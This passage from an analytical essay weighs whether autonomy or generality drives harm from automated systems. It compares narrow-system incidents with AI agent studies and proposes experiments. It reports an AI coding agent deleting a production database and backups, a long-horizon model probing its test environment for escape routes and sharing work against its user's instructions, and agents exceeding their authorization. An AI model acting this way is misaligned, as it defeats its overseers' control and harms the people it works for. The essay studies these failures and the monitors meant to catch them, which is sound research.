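But the other factors can still be very large. Knight's server made about 89,000 trades a minute, and the SEC warned that such speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The worm increased the number of copies by copying itself. In the flash crash, the harm per action also varied, because selling one more contract does little in a calm market but can push the price down a lot once the buyers have gone.

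| Case | What limited the harm | What increased it |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | A five-second pause, which none of the programs could plan around | Programs reacting to one another's trades |
| Knight Capital | The program could only trade | Speed, and no automatic stop |
| Cruise | The car could only drive, and one update fixed the fault | The same fault in all 950 copies |
| 1988 worm | It had no instructions to destroy data | Uncontrolled copying, and no off switch |

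The cases suggest that the harm from narrow systems is bounded, but that the bound depends at least as much on what a system can reach and how fast someone can stop it as on how few things it can do. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, a working $2 million limit on those positions would have kept the loss to around $140,000 without making the program less autonomous.

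Speed matters for software agents too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. That is too short for most people to notice and intervene. Agents like this run on general models, but deleting a database takes very little generality.

These cases don't show how often narrow autonomous systems cause harm, because nobody investigates such systems when they work properly. The cases don't measure catastrophic risk either, since the largest direct loss among them is less than half of the $1 billion that California's frontier AI law treats as catastrophic.

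Waymo's data include all the uneventful miles, so they avoid the first problem, but they still have the second. If something has never happened in $n$ miles, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/n$. For 271.3 million miles, that limit is about one event per 90 million miles. A faulty update that made every car in the fleet fail at once could be much rarer than that and still be a disaster.

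### A general model with more time

Unlike these narrow systems, a general model can look for a way around whatever is stopping it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to work by itself for very long periods. In limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

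Most of the failures came from too much persistence. When a restriction blocked the model, it often kept trying, including by looking for ways out of its test environment, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. It also shared work outside the company against its user's instructions. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to something nobody would have approved.

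OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

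This is good evidence that short tests can miss problems in long runs. It is weaker evidence that autonomy caused those problems, because the new model differed from its predecessors in training and ability as well as in how long it worked. A cleaner test would compare the same model on short and long runs, or under different approval rules.

### Experiments that keep the model fixed

Only a few experiments come close to measuring how much harm autonomy does without generality, and most of them measure overreach or mistakes instead of harm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the most direct test of approval rules. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another had a model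 review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules for which types of action to allow, block or ask about.

The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Most people had set their rules to "ask" and then said yes when asked. People personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

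Yan's figures imply that even people who had to approve each action let through about 40% of the overreach. There was no unsupervised group, but the actions were scripted, so all seven would have gone ahead if no one had checked them. Approval therefore blocked about 60% of the overreach, which is a real benefit but much less protection than a rule requiring human approval seems to provide. People might be more careful with their own money and files, though.

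An approval step could use a model instead of a person. *SEAM* (2026) showed models the same screens they had seen as agents and asked whether to stop or proceed. Across five model settings, the agents went ahead with 16% to 68% of the harmful tasks that the same model said should stop. A second copy of the model with a veto would have blocked 53% to 88% of the harmful actions if it had given the same answers. This would be less useful if the copy also blocked many harmless actions.

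It may also help if agents consult the user before finishing a task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four models on 286 tasks under several settings, with 6,864 runs in total. Agents did something outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 14.0% when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't. But the agents chose when to consult, and they may have done so on tasks where the limits were clearer. Requiring consultation in a random half of the runs would show whether consultation itself lowers the rate.

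Most of the evidence on running time supports the same conclusion. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) found that agents often behaved unsafely only after several apparently safe steps. In one analysis, about 81% of the failures had appeared by turn 13 and the last came at turn 19, so a 13-turn test would have missed nearly a fifth of them.

Repeated runs also exposed more failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of cases when it had one attempt, and failed at least once in 8% of cases when it had five. If each attempt had failed independently, the 8% would have been about 14%. The gap suggests that the same situations tend to cause failures each time. Many copies of one model could then make the same mistake together, as Cruise's cars might have.

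Agents also become less reliable as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so about two-thirds of the work in a typical run would follow an uncorrected error. A person who checked the work halfway through and fixed the error would reduce that to about a sixth.

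An agent's performance can decline suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model occasionally starts to behave erratically and rarely recovers. Average performance could therefore give an owner false confidence about leaving an agent alone with the company's accounts.

In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), average success across ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. A higher failure rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because an agent that gets stuck may do less damage than one that finishes the wrong job. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of running time.

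Putting a model inside an agent can also change its behaviour. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models alone and in agent software for scientific work. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct harmful requests alone, 20% inside one agent and 24% inside another. A third agent caused no increase in any of the four models tested. Autonomy may not be the cause of the increases, because agent software can give a model new tools and instructions as well as more independence.

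These experiments make it likely that the same model does more unwanted things when it runs longer or with weaker checks. They don't show how much more real-world damage results. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that researchers can vary permission cleanly. Its agent either needed approval for every message, needed it only for potentially sensitive ones, or sent everything itself. But the study measured people's privacy concerns and trust, so it doesn't show which arrangement caused the most harm.

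### What would settle the question

A better experiment would vary autonomy and generality together and measure damage. Researchers could build a simulated company with payments, customer records and machinery, then give a narrow program and a general agent the same job and the same access. Each would run with and without human approval. If $H$ is the average damage, the extra effect of removing supervision from the general agent is

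$$\Delta = (H_{\text{general, alone}} - H_{\text{general, supervised}}) - (H_{\text{narrow, alone}} - H_{\text{narrow, supervised}})$$

If removing supervision from the narrow program caused a lot of damage, that would be a strong argument for an autonomy threshold that ignores generality. If it caused little damage but $\Delta$ was large, the danger would come mainly from combining autonomy with generality. The researchers should also vary the running time and the number of copies, since an experiment with one copy would miss anything like the flash crash. They should report the worst runs as well as the average.

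Regulators could collect similar evidence from real deployments. They would need incident reports, hours of operation, the approval rules in force and a record of what each system could access. Without hours of operation, they could count incidents but not calculate a rate. IIHS had this problem with every robotaxi firm except Waymo.

Catastrophic risk would still be the hardest to measure. By the same $3/n$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a disaster. A simple trading program could probably complete that many in a simulated market, but for a general agent that works for a day at a time, they would take more than 8,000 years of running time.
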